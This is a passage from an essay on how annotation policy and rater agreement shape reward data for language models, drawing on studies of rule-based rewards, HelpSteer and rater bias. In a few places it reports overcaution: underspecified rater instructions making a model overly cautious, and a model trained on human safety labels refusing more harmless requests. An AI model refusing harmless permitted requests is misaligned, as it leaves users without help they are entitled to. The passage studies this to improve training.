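Inconsistent labels can also make a product less safe. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) report that when OpenAI's raters ranked replies to users who mentioned self-harm, some favored replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other regions. They explain that raters with underspecified instructions may have to fall back on personal biases, which can make a model overly cautious or judgmental. Correcting this often requires relabeling data or collecting more, and a policy change can require the same. Discarding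 annotations, such as half of those collected for HelpSteer2, is also expensive.

This is a strong argument for a written policy, but a weaker one for comparing raters with each other. In a pool made up mostly of Americans, the rater who penalized the hotline number might well have had the low agreement score. Checking labels against a rule that replies must suit the user's location would have caught the mistake whatever the majority thought.

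Once a policy is detailed enough for raters to agree on, a language model may be able to apply it. Mu and colleagues divided their policy into yes-or-no statements, such as whether a reply contains a short apology or criticizes the user. A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true, and a weighted sum of these estimates formed part of the reward. They labeled only 518 answers by hand to tune the prompts. On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, the resulting model scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety labels. The two were about equally safe, but the model trained on human labels refused more harmless requests. The method needs a capable grader, since the largest model judged 94% of the statements correctly and the smallest only 44%.

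Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant stakeholders have already deliberated and settled the policy. Agreement scoring can help enforce such a policy, but stakeholders can't use it to decide what the policy should be.

### Four disagreements and who should go

A rater may make a factual error when, for example, two answers recommend different doses of a medicine. Disagreeing with the other raters is only a reason to check the item against a reliable source. The project should remove a rater who repeatedly chooses the wrong dose on checked items, because that rater lacks the knowledge for this work, but they could still judge other subjects.

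Agreement is the right standard when raters are asked to apply a written rule. Suppose the policy forbids refusals that criticize the user, and a rater keeps preferring "That request is reprehensible" to a polite refusal. If this continues after further training, the project should remove the rater for not applying the policy, even if they sincerely believe that such users deserve criticism. When many raters split on an item, the project should review the rule first, because a rater who reads an unclear rule differently from the majority has not broken it. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a ban on "offensive language" that does not specify whether raters should allow quoting such language for educational purposes.

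When raters judge tone, the grounds for removing one depend on the question they were asked. Coyne argues that no fact settles whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, and that the company's property rights and reputation give it the strongest claim to decide. If the company has described the tone it wants, it can remove a rater who ignores the description. If it is asking which tone people like, it can remove raters only for carelessness, not for their taste. Coyne treats whether a tone is culturally appropriate as a question about a community's standards. In that case, the company can remove a rater who doesn't know the community, such as one unfamiliar with how Korean speakers address an elderly stranger.

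Raters may disagree about a moral question, such as whether it is acceptable to discipline a pet physically. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, Coyne denies that raters are supplying evidence. The company can decide the question itself, in which case it should write down its decision and judge raters on whether they comply with it. Or it can leave the decision to a representative panel. It should then remove panel members only if they fail to do the task, for example by not reading the answers, and never for the side they take.

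The line between the second and fourth cases is not always clear. Oesterling and colleagues point out that a principle such as encouraging "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood" is ambiguous, and that clarifying it requires choosing whose understanding of those values to adopt. A manager who means only to clarify the guidelines may therefore be settling a moral dispute.

### When one comparison mixes several questions

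A more practical objection is that raters usually give one verdict on everything. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA asked raters of computer code to consider whether it had enough comments and followed established coding styles, in addition to the standard guidelines, and the raters combined all this into a single score. A rater with low agreement might have missed a bug, ignored a style rule or simply preferred fuller explanations, and each would call for a different response.

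Combining questions also lets one judgment distort another. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group score the overall quality of answers and another mark specific errors. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. The researchers then had models write in assertive or cautious tones and checked a sample of the answers themselves. Raters missed more factual errors when the tone was assertive.

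Coyne proposes splitting annotation into separate dimensions, each with its own raters, instructions and tests. A rater who failed the questions about medicine could then continue to judge tone. But raters may still not judge each dimension independently. Hosking and colleagues showed raters some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored these lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. The raters also marked the mismatched answers as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions, although neither depends on the prompt. A bad overall impression seems to have influenced these specific judgments. The same effect may help explain why correctness and helpfulness scores were so close in HelpSteer2, although incorrect answers are usually unhelpful anyway.

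Splitting a rule into factual questions can change the verdict. In *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023), some participants reported whether certain features were present, such as whether a dog was large. Others saw a building's pet rules and judged whether the dog violated them. The researchers ran similar experiments with a dress code, a school meal policy and rules for online comments, using 2,000 items in each and 20 people per item under each condition. Inferring violations from the reported features produced more violations than asking people to judge the rule directly. The average difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for dogs and meals and less than 8 for clothing and comments. Giving the first group more context did not remove the difference.

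Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people are more lenient when their answer amounts to an accusation. If a project derives its gold answers from a checklist of features but asks raters whether a reply breaks the rule, it will mark some raters wrong for being as lenient as most people are. A company may want the stricter result, but then it should ask its raters the checklist questions too.

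Developers must combine separate dimensions into one reward. In 2022, Anthropic collected labels for helpfulness and harmlessness separately. As Chalkidis describes, it then managed the tension between them by adjusting their weights. Coyne acknowledges that splitting annotation doesn't settle these weights and suggests asking whether designers, evidence or a representative body should set them. Otherwise, a company could let a representative panel judge what is offensive and then give its verdicts almost no weight in training.
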